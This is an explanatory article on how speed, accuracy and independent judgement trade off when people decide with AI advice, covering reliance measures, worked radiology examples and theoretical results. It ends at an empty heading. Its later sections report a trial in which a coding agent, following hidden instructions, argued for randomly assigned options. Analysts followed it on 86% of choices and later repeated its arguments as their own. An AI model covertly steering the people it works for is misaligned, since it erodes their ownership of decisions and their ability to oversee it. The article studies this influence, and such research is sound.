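# Speed, accuracy and independent judgement in human-AI decision workflows

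## What do speed, accuracy and independence mean in a decision workflow?

A human-AI decision workflow is the sequence of steps by which a person and an AI system reach a decision together. Doctors use such workflows for diagnosis, banks for loans and employers for hiring. Usually the AI system produces a recommendation (an answer, a prediction or a proposed action), and a person decides what to do with it. Designers generally want the decision to be fast, correct and the person's own. These aims are in tension. Each also has several meanings, so a workflow can do well on one meaning of "fast" or "independent" and badly on another.

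A radiologist reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with an AI system that draws a box around anything resembling a tumour. She looks at the image and the boxes and decides whether to call the patient back for further tests. She can call back a patient whose scan has no boxes, or dismiss a box as harmless tissue. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call someone in her position a "human-in-the-loop", a person who keeps the power to override the AI's recommendation. A radiologist who confirms every box without looking also has this power, so having it doesn't show how much of the decision was her own.

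### Speed

Person-time is the total minutes people spend working on a case. Elapsed time runs from the case's arrival until somebody closes it, including any time in a queue. Throughput is the number of cases a clinic finishes in an hour or a day.

Suppose a clinic has two radiologists, each of whom needs five minutes to read a scan. If they divide the scans, each scan takes five minutes of person-time and the clinic finishes 24 an hour. If both read every scan, at the same time in separate rooms, each scan takes ten minutes of person-time and the clinic finishes 12 an hour, but each result is still ready five minutes after reading starts. If an AI system moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue, the patients most likely to be ill get their results sooner and the others wait a little longer, while the radiologists do the same amount of work.

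Experiments on AI advice often measure only one of these quantities. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), for example, measures efficiency by completion time, which is the person-time a participant spends on each task. Saving person-time raises throughput only if the person's attention was the bottleneck, and it does little for a patient who waits three weeks for a scanner appointment.

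### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct. It can be higher or lower than the accuracy of the AI alone or of the radiologist working alone.

A single accuracy percentage doesn't show which errors people make. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a cancer. A reader who declares every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses every cancer. Another reader finds 9 of the 10 cancers and calls back 50 healthy women. Her accuracy is only 94.9%, but hardly anyone would prefer the first reader. Missed cases and false alarms need separate counts because they harm different people in different ways, and because an AI system can reduce one while increasing the other. When the system marks more suspicious areas on scans, readers usually miss fewer tumours but make more needless call-backs.

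Some researchers also give credit for well-judged confidence. Le and colleagues use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a person gave to an answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better. On a single question, someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong.

All this assumes a right answer that somebody can eventually check, as a biopsy provides for the mammogram. Many professional decisions have no such answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that there is often more than one reasonable way to choose what to measure or to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in career and relationship advice. It proposes looking at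 outcomes instead, such as whether the user achieved the goal, if necessary weeks later. But outcomes depend partly on luck, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound.

### Three senses of independence

A person has procedural independence if she forms a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, or without seeing it at all. Le and colleagues describe two workflows that differ on this point. In a human-first workflow, which radiologists call second reading, the person makes a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. In an AI-first workflow, which radiologists call concurrent reading, the recommendation is there from the start.

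The errors of the person and the AI are statistically independent if one being wrong does not make the other more likely to be wrong. The practical value of a second opinion depends on this independence. If a radiologist and an AI system each miss 10% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same tumour in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases.

Suppose two doctors learned from the same flawed textbook, which described a certain dangerous growth as harmless. Each examines the patient alone and writes down a diagnosis before they talk, so they have complete procedural independence, but both call the growth harmless. If all their misses come from that textbook error, they miss the same 10% of tumours, and the second doctor adds expense but no protection. An AI system can share a radiologist's errors in the same way if it learned from scans labelled by similarly trained radiologists.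 Conversely, a radiologist who sees the AI's boxes first but ignores them lacks procedural independence, yet her errors remain as unrelated to the AI's as if the software were off.

Retained competence is a person's ability to do the task, and to notice a bad recommendation, without the AI. It changes slowly, so a radiologist with twenty years' experience who moves to an AI-first workflow gives up procedural independence on the first day but loses almost no skill that day. A trainee might be in the opposite position. If the software requires a first answer before it shows the AI's, he can click anything and wait. The log will record a judgement made before advice, even though he has learned nothing.

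Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the AI replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to a loss of skill. If an AI system never erred, its users would never accept wrong advice from it, but they could still forget how to do the work. Whether that would matter depends partly on how much more accurate the AI is than they are.

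### How researchers measure influence

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure the use of AI advice, also describes the switch fraction. This is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to the AI's answer.

Two people can have the same agreement fraction but very different switch fractions. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 scans, first alone and then with the AI's advice. The first disagrees with the AI on 20 scans and switches to its answer on 15 of them. The second disagrees on 5 and never switches. Both end with an agreement fraction of 95%, but the first has a switch fraction of 75% and the second of zero. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that a reader has lost independence, since two competent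 readers should agree most of the time when the images are clear. For this reason, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, exclude cases without an initial disagreement from their measures of appropriate reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go further and define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one. Under this definition, reliance is undefined when the two match.

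For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) describes as common in the psychology of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the radiologist first estimates a growth at 12 millimetres, the AI estimates 20, and she settles on 18, the weight of advice is (18 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 0.75, meaning that she moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's, and switching can't be measured in that case either.

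Switching and weight of advice can both be measured without knowing the correct answer, because they compare people's answers only with the AI's advice, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes for switching. Both also require an answer given before seeing the advice, which an AI-first workflow does not produce. For some of its data, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead uses a control group that worked without AI. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the people who saw its advice do, then three quarters of the possible change towards the AI's answer has taken place. This estimate applies to the group and does not identify which individuals changed their minds.

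In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review, researchers ask participants for a first answer, which turns the experiment into a human-first workflow. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may stick to a guess once they have made it. A switch fraction from the laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to decisions in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

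A changed answer also does not prove that the advice had an effect, because a radiologist who changes her answer after seeing an AI's box might have done so anyway on a second look. Randomising the advice removes this doubt. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial of this kind with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks. For each judgement call, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, without the participants' knowledge. If the agent had no influence, people would side with it half the time on average, whatever their own preferences. Suppose instead that 70% choose option A when the agent favours A, and 30% choose A when it favours B. The coin flip is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the gap of 40 percentage points is due to the agent's influence.

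Randomising measures influence averaged over many people, so it cannot show that a given person would have decided differently. It also cannot distinguish someone persuaded by a good argument from someone who went along to save effort. A hospital could hardly randomise which patients' tumours the software marks, so the method suits laboratory cases and questions on which both answers are reasonable.

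### Accepting and rejecting advice

Where a right answer exists, four things can happen to a recommendation.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Correct decision | Wrong decision (overreliance) |
| **Person rejects it** | Wrong decision (underreliance) | Correct decision |

The lower right cell holds only for choices between two options. With three or more, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and still pick another wrong answer.

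Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions, each between two options, and an AI system that is right on seven. A person who accepts every recommendation gets 7 right, and a person who rejects every one gets 3. Someone who accepts seven recommendations gets all 10 decisions right if those are the seven good ones. If she picks the seven at random, she can expect 5.8 correct decisions, fewer than the AI alone. At worst, she accepts all three bad recommendations, rejects three good ones, and gets 4 right. Her acceptance rate is 70% in all three cases. Compared with the AI alone, she gains a correct decision each time she rejects a bad recommendation and loses one each time she rejects a good one, so overriding the AI improves accuracy only if she is right more often than wrong when she does it.

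Published rates of overreliance can be hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose an AI gives a radiologist ten wrong recommendations. She had already made the same mistake on four of them, and she switches to the AI's wrong answer on three of the other six. Counting every wrong recommendation she ends up agreeing with gives 70%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases of initial disagreement, which would give 3 out of 6, or 50%. The 50% figure is closer to the AI's effect on her judgement, while the 70% figure is closer to how often patients received a wrong reading.

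Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of overreliance. If an AI system is right in 80% of its disagreements with a person, and she cannot tell when, her best policy is to always accept its recommendation. She will then accept a wrong recommendation in one disagreement out of five, and the usual definition counts each of these as overreliance even though she could not have done better. In their framework, a person over-relies only if she follows the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. They also divide any loss in performance into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. This is useful because the two losses need different remedies. Someone who misjudges how good the AI is may only need to see its track record, but that will not help someone who already knows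 the record and cannot tell when the AI is wrong. The usual definition still works for labelling a single decision after the fact.

Designers who keep a person in the workflow hope for complementarity, which means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. If the radiologist is right 80% of the time, the AI 90%, and the two together 87%, the AI has helped her but there is no complementarity. There would be if the two together were right 93% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues use a looser definition that compares the combination only with the AI alone. The two definitions are equivalent whenever the AI is more accurate than the person.

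Overreliance is often attributed to two psychological tendencies, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence, as when the radiologist inspects the boxes and never looks at the rest of the image. Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's own estimate toward the first answer one encounters. The radiologist may study the whole image carefully and still measure the growth at 18 millimetres because the AI had said 20, when she would have said 12 on her own. In a human-first workflow, anchoring can also lead her to give the AI's answer too little weight, because her own answer came first.

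## Why can all three not be maximised at once?

The argument that speed, accuracy and independence conflict rests on four claims:

1. Forming an independent judgement takes person-time.
2. AI saves person-time by replacing part of the work of judging.
3. What people see first changes what they conclude.
4. A person can raise accuracy above the AI's only on cases where the AI is wrong and the person can tell.

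If all four hold, a radiologist who studies every scan before looking at the AI's boxes works slowly, while one who starts from the boxes works faster but less independently. Neither is sure to be more accurate than the AI alone.

The claim about adding accuracy follows almost entirely from arithmetic, but the others concern people and tasks, and they have exceptions. The conflict between speed, accuracy and independent judgement therefore usually holds in practice, but a workflow can sometimes avoid it where one of the claims fails.

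### Does an independent judgement take time?

Leaving people to make their own judgement usually takes more time, though the amount varies a lot. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared a design in which the AI recommends an answer with a hypothesis-driven design, in which it offers evidence about possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. Participants took 28.9 seconds per decision with recommendations and 48.5 seconds with the hypothesis-driven design, but their Brier scores were not significantly better with the slower design.

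Asking people for their own answer first can also add very little time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, and the others made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) note in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that the time spent did not differ between the two workflows. This may be because everyone had to consider 33 possible findings for each image, so those who saw the AI's answers early still had most of the work to do.

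The conflict disappears if judging takes almost no time. Someone who can tell at a glance whether a photograph is blurred loses almost no time by answering before she sees the AI's answer. But few people need AI advice on such questions. The more useful case is a task where the answer is slow to find but quick to check.

### Which part of the work does the AI replace?

An AI system can save time by searching for evidence or by weighing it, but only weighing it takes over the person's judgement. A court tool shows the difference. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, a court can grant a default judgment, but it must first verify that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement met and cites the relevant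 lines and tables in the case file, which averages about 55 pages.

In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster, averaged across requirements, than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a long search through the documents, with up to 62% fewer errors and up to 34% less time. For example, finding the date of a debtor's last payment in 55 pages is tedious, but once the date is on the screen, it is easy to check whether it falls within the four-year limit. Students with the assistant gave up procedural independence because they worked from a recommendation, but they had the evidence to reach their own conclusion.

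Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students. AI highlighting, which directs readers to parts of a legal complaint, cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries, which make it easier to skip the complaint itself, improved neither speed nor quality.

In other tasks the AI does displace judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to decide whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. Spending less time is sensible if the AI is right. But when the estimate was under 25%, seeing it also lowered, by an estimated 2.7 percentage points, the chance that people's own judgement would have been right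 without the AI's help. Across all statements the loss was only about 0.1 points, so the effort people skipped on this task would have added little.

### Does the first answer people see change what they conclude?

In the X-ray experiment, the software put a red triangle beside a finding whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%. Findings at 59% and 61% are practically the same, but only the second gets a triangle, so comparing them tests the effect of the triangle itself. Reaching the 60% threshold raised the chance of reporting the finding by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start, and by 11 points among those who had made their own diagnosis first.

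AI-first readers were drawn towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On findings that specialists seldom disagree about, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, against 94% for human-first readers. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Because the AI was usually right, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was 91% in the AI-first group and 90% in the human-first group, a difference the experiment was too small to establish. The pull was also weak on findings that need immediate care, where it would have mattered most. AI-first readers reported 67% of those the AI flagged and human-first readers 65%, perhaps because people look harder when an animal's life is at stake.

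People can start making different mistakes while their average accuracy stays about the same. Benk found that participants who received recommendations needed less evidence before giving a positive answer than a control group. Participants in the hypothesis-driven design showed no significant shift. A hospital that compared the two designs only on average accuracy would miss that one of them had changed how much evidence its doctors required.

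### When can a person add accuracy?

A simple formula makes the condition precise. Let pH be the accuracy of the person alone and pAI the accuracy of the AI alone, on a choice between two options. H is the rate at which the person adopts right advice that goes against her own view, and F is the rate at which she adopts wrong advice that goes against it. *Beyond AI advice* then gives the accuracy of the advised person as:

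accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − F) + (1 − pH)pAI·H

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong and she rejects its advice. The third covers cases where she is wrong, the AI is right and she takes its advice. The formula assumes that their errors are statistically independent and that she never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

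Subtracting pAI shows when the advised person beats the AI:

pH(1 − pAI)(1 − F) > (1 − pH)pAI(1 − H)

The left side is the share of cases in which she corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which she rejects a correct answer. As the AI improves, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so she must get better at telling good advice from bad just to match the AI's accuracy on its own.

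If she cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones at all, H and F are equal and the formula reduces to a weighted average of pH and pAI. Taking more advice moves her towards the AI's accuracy if the AI is better, but her accuracy cannot exceed the higher of the two. Schoeffer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that she forms a view of her own. They show that her expected accuracy never exceeds the AI's if she cannot distinguish right from wrong recommendations. They also prove that a person who overrides the AI more than twice as often as it errs must be less accurate than the AI, however well she chooses what to override. If the AI is right 90% of the time, this applies to anyone who rejects more than 20% of its recommendations.

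### A worked example

Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and takes 4 minutes a case, and the AI is right 85% of the time. In an AI-first workflow she spends 1.5 minutes checking each recommendation. She takes the AI's side in 80% of the cases where it is right and she would have been wrong (H = 0.80), and in 70% of those where it is wrong and she would have been right (F = 0.70). Her accuracy is then:

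0.75 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.15 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.84

In a human-first workflow, she does the full 4 minutes of work, then spends another minute considering the AI's answer. Having already committed to an answer, she changes her mind less often (H = 0.34 and F = 0.20). The same calculation gives 80%.

Now suppose the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, perhaps because the software misreads images from the hospital's new scanner. She does not notice and treats its advice as before.

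| Workflow | Minutes per case | Accuracy, AI at 85% | Accuracy, AI at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 85% | 50% |
| AI-first | 1.5 | 84% | 59% |
| Human-first | 5 | 80% | 72% |
| Person alone | 4 | 75% | 75% |

Preserving independent judgement with the human-first workflow adds 3.5 minutes per case and lowers accuracy by about 4 points in ordinary times, but raises accuracy by 13 points when the AI fails. On accuracy alone, it is worthwhile only if the AI is in its failed state on about a quarter of cases or more, or equivalently if the AI's average accuracy is below about 77%. A hospital might still choose it when failures are rarer, since a run of missed tumours can do more harm than the same number of mistakes spread over several years. However, when the AI fails, the human-first workflow is still 3 points less accurate than having no AI.

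The human-first values of H and F are averages from data in *Beyond AI advice*, but the two accuracies, the times and the AI-first values are assumptions. The AI-first values are also hard to measure, because that workflow doesn't record the person's initial answer.

The example also keeps H and F fixed while the AI deteriorates, although a person who noticed the failures would start rejecting more advice. Experiments may also contradict the model. In at least one, people in a human-first workflow did worse as the AI failed, even though deciding first would seem to help them notice failures sooner, because they already have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

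The assumption that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated is also doubtful. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that their errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. In the most extreme version of the worked example, the person would be wrong on every case the AI gets wrong, so she could never correct it. The AI-first workflow would reach 83% accuracy and the human-first one 78%, and no way of using the advice could get above 85%.

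Shared errors are a particular problem for someone who does not know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder model a person who makes a numerical forecast and sees the AI's forecast, knowing only that the AI tracks the truth to some minimum degree. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to offset each other, she can be certain of not becoming less accurate on average if she adjusts her forecast cautiously towards any new information in the AI's. If their errors go in the same direction, she can use the AI this safely only if her own forecasts are noisy enough, and the AI good enough, to outweigh the overlap. An expert may therefore have no safe way to benefit from an AI that would help a novice.

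### What if the AI's errors are predictable, or absent?

Suppose somebody could tell in advance which 15% of cases the AI will get wrong. The AI could decide the rest, and a person could judge those 15% without advice. That would take an average of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 minutes of the person's time per case. Accuracy would be 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.75, or about 96%, and every judgement the person made would be procedurally independent. This workflow would be both faster and more accurate than either advice workflow in the table.

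Even a calibrated AI may not show which of its answers are doubtful, though designers usually hope its stated confidence will do this. An AI is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 85% of the answers to which it gives 85% confidence. If it gives 85% confidence to every answer and 85% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found something close to this in some of its datasets, where confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

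The conflict disappears if the AI never errs, because accepting every recommendation is then both the fastest and the most accurate policy. Independent judgement adds nothing to accuracy in this case, though people might want it for other reasons, such as keeping their skills.

An AI can approach this situation while still making plenty of mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on human fact-checkers to predict results for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division of labour between people and AI beat full automation by 2.3 percentage points with the older GPT-4o, but the predicted gain with the newer model was 0.4 points. People could still be expected to do better than the newer model on about 14% of statements, but mostly by a small margin.

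### The frontier, and why many workflows lie below it

A workflow is on what economists call the frontier if no available alternative is better on one aim and at least as good on the others. In the worked example, where the AI is 85% accurate, the human-first workflow and the unaided person can both be on the frontier, because the first is more accurate and the second is a minute faster. The AI alone is faster and slightly more accurate than the AI-first workflow, so the AI-first workflow is on the frontier only if the designer values the scrutiny that the person still provides.

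The three goals fully conflict only on the frontier, and many real workflows are below it. The fact-checking experiment compared several workflows directly. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI settled on its own.

| Workflow in the fact-checking experiment | Accuracy | Person-time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
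| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI settles the cases it is confident about; people judge the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI settles the cases it is confident about; people judge the rest and see its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Showing people the AI's estimate on every statement made poor use of both the people and the AI. When the AI was confident, people would have done better to follow it, but they gave their own opinions too much weight. When it was unsure, its estimate gave them little information. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about made the workflow more accurate and cut the total time people spent by almost two thirds.

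Procedural independence then caused no measurable loss of accuracy. The workflow that hid the AI's estimate was 0.2 points less accurate than the one that showed it, and the difference was not statistically significant. It also took less person-time, but the AI settled a slightly wider range of statements in that workflow, so the saving does not show that people worked faster without the estimate. In both workflows, no person looked at the statements the AI had settled, so a designer who wants a human judgement on every case still faces the conflict.

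Courts and hospitals also have room to improve. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to verify more than a dozen requirements in a debt case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment and found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented the judgment. When checks are this rushed, better tools can improve speed and accuracy together.

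*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) summarises the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which compared the usual reading by two radiologists with a workflow in which AI helped decide whether a scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. The new workflow reduced reading workload by 44.3% and detected a larger share of cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms. Heydari notes that the trial compared two institutional workflows, so it does not show whether radiologists and AI together beat the AI alone, or how years of working this way would affect the radiologists' skill.

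### What has been proved about combining predictions?

The closest result to an impossibility theorem concerns only accuracy. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) considers two or more calibrated agents, human or artificial, who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A fixed rule turns their probabilities into a single answer, for example by averaging them or following the most confident agent. The rule's designer knows nothing about how the agents' predictions are related.

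Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. They prove that the only reliable rules are those that essentially always follow the same agent. Any rule that really combines the agents' predictions will, in some situations, be less accurate than every one of them.

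In an invented example of how this can happen, two of ten scans are harmless, one shows a rare tumour and seven show a common tumour.

- **The radiologist** cannot tell the harmless scans from the rare tumour. She gives those three a one-in-three chance of cancer, and she is certain about the seven common tumours. She calls the three healthy and gets 9 of the 10 right.
- **The AI** cannot tell the harmless scans from the common tumours. It gives those nine a seven-in-nine chance of cancer, and it is certain about the rare tumour. It calls all ten cancer and gets 8 right.

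The radiologist and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. On two harmless scans, the AI gives a 78% probability of cancer, while the radiologist gives a 67% probability that the scan is healthy. If the final decision follows whoever is more confident, it is wrong on both of these scans and right on 8 of the 10. When we add ten more scans on which the radiologist and the AI swap roles, each of them gets 17 of the 20 right, but following the more confident one gets only 16 right. Averaging their probabilities also gets 16 right.

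A probability that is calibrated on its own may not be calibrated once the other agent's prediction is known. In the example, when one agent gives one in three and the other gives seven in nine, the scan is always harmless. Neither agent can learn this from its own record alone. A hospital that kept both sets of predictions with the biopsy results could learn the pattern, and would then get all 20 scans right.

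The theorem therefore has three exceptions. The first is having data on how the agents' predictions and the outcomes vary together. The second is statistical independence, which the classic results about majority voting assume but nobody can guarantee between a person and an AI. The third is complete certainty. A workflow can safely follow one agent by default and let a second override it only when the second is certain, because a calibrated agent is always right when it is certain. A confidence of 95% is not enough. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other correct only obvious mistakes.

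The result is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only yes-or-no questions, fixed rules without randomness, and accuracy measured as the share of correct answers. If accuracy is measured by squared error instead, as in the Brier score, simple averaging always does at least as well as the worst agent. The theorem also concerns guarantees that must hold in every possible situation, so it does not show how often a sensible rule fails in practice. Experimental results are mixed. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Heydari cites, found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. The proof also leaves out how long anyone takes and who answers first.

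## What happens when the AI gives its answer first?

When the AI answers first, people usually finish sooner and often make fewer mistakes, but their conclusions also shift towards the AI's. This shift can help or harm when there is a right answer. Accuracy figures won't show it when several answers are defensible, and the most direct evidence on such decisions comes from the coin-flip trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues.

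### The coin-flip trial

Anthropic notes that people usually assume experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an AI agent. Anthropic's trial tested this assumption with 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. According to a Chinese news report on the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), all of them had passed a test of the subject and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

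Each analyst worked for a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, in which about 40% of its member farms had enrolled. The board was deciding whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by at least roughly 3 to 4%. The analysts received data on the farms and worked with the coding agent Claude Code to estimate the gain and recommend a decision.

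To get an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices that the board had left open. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent on each choice.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Sided with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
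| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members | 81% |

Both options are reasonable in every row. For example, if the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare might rise while yield per unit of cost stayed flat, and a board could sensibly care about either. But each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's threshold.

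For each analyst and each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this option as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point, and defend it as strongly as the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would prefer. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that no participant suspected that the agent's preferences came from outside.

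### How far did the analysts follow?

On the four analytical choices, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect of the coin flip, measured as the gap between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options, was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

The two figures are consistent if no analyst picked an option just to oppose the agent. In that case, the coin decided 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option either way, and the agent favoured that option about half the time by chance. This adds 14 points of agreement to the 72, which gives 86%.

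In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent did. A coin flip then determined whether the agent would agree or object. Analysts changed sides in 60% of cases when it objected and 6% when it agreed, a difference of 53 points before rounding. The 6% is a baseline for how often analysts change their minds without an objection from the agent. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code and then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst agreed to use its recommendation.

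Few analysts had such a plan. On 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, and Cornelißen reports that many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Much of the agent's influence therefore came from giving analysts a first opinion when they had none, which is easier than changing an expert's mind.

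The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended an extension, compared with 36% when it favoured stopping. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), so an agent without influence would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The researchers also estimated that the agent's preference made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110). With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of either kind.

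Most analysts had little left to decide when they reached the recommendation, because their estimate, which the agent had already shaped, was either above or below the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

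### Whose judgement did the analysts think it was?

After the task, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their choices accurately. When they justified these choices in a questionnaire, without access to the conversation, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

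The 15% is weaker evidence of self-deception than it might appear. The questionnaire asked why the analysts had picked one option over the other, and someone who found an argument convincing would naturally give the argument and leave out where it came from. But the figure does show that a written justification is a poor guide to how much an AI influenced a decision. Confidence was no better a guide, since analysts who followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence in their conclusions at an average of 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who resisted at least once averaged 73.

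According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, the agent's influence did not reliably vary with participants' research experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI. The trial was too small to rule out moderate differences between groups. Participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, so people with years of experience measuring crop yields might have been less influenced.

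### Did the agent make the work faster and better?

The analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for another 11 analysts who did the same task without AI. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent found serious flaws in the method or code of 3 of the 50 analyses done with it (6%) and 6 of the 11 done without it (55%).

Chance alone would rarely produce such a wide gap in flaws. But 新智元 reports that the 11 analysts chose to work without AI, so the comparison does not show that the agent caused the improvement. People who turn down an AI tool may differ from those who accept it in skill, patience or work habits, any of which could affect both their speed and their errors. The evidence that the agent influenced the analysts' choices is much stronger, because the coin flip rules out such differences in that comparison.

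Work done faster with an agent can also be worse. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a large US company's data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, which meant they finished less. This study has the same weakness as the comparison with the 11 analysts. The participants chose how much to delegate, and weaker analysts may simply have delegated more.

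The coin-flip trial has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection registration gives against choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the results. The choice of analysis seems unlikely to explain a 72-point effect, but the borderline result on the final recommendation deserves more caution. The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the participants had no more than two years of professional experience in analysis.

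Perhaps most importantly, the agent had instructions to argue for one side. An agent that mentioned its preference in passing might have less influence. But agents have preferences even without such instructions. When the researchers didn't assign the agent a side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so in ordinary use it might push many teams in the same direction.

### What happens when there is a right answer?

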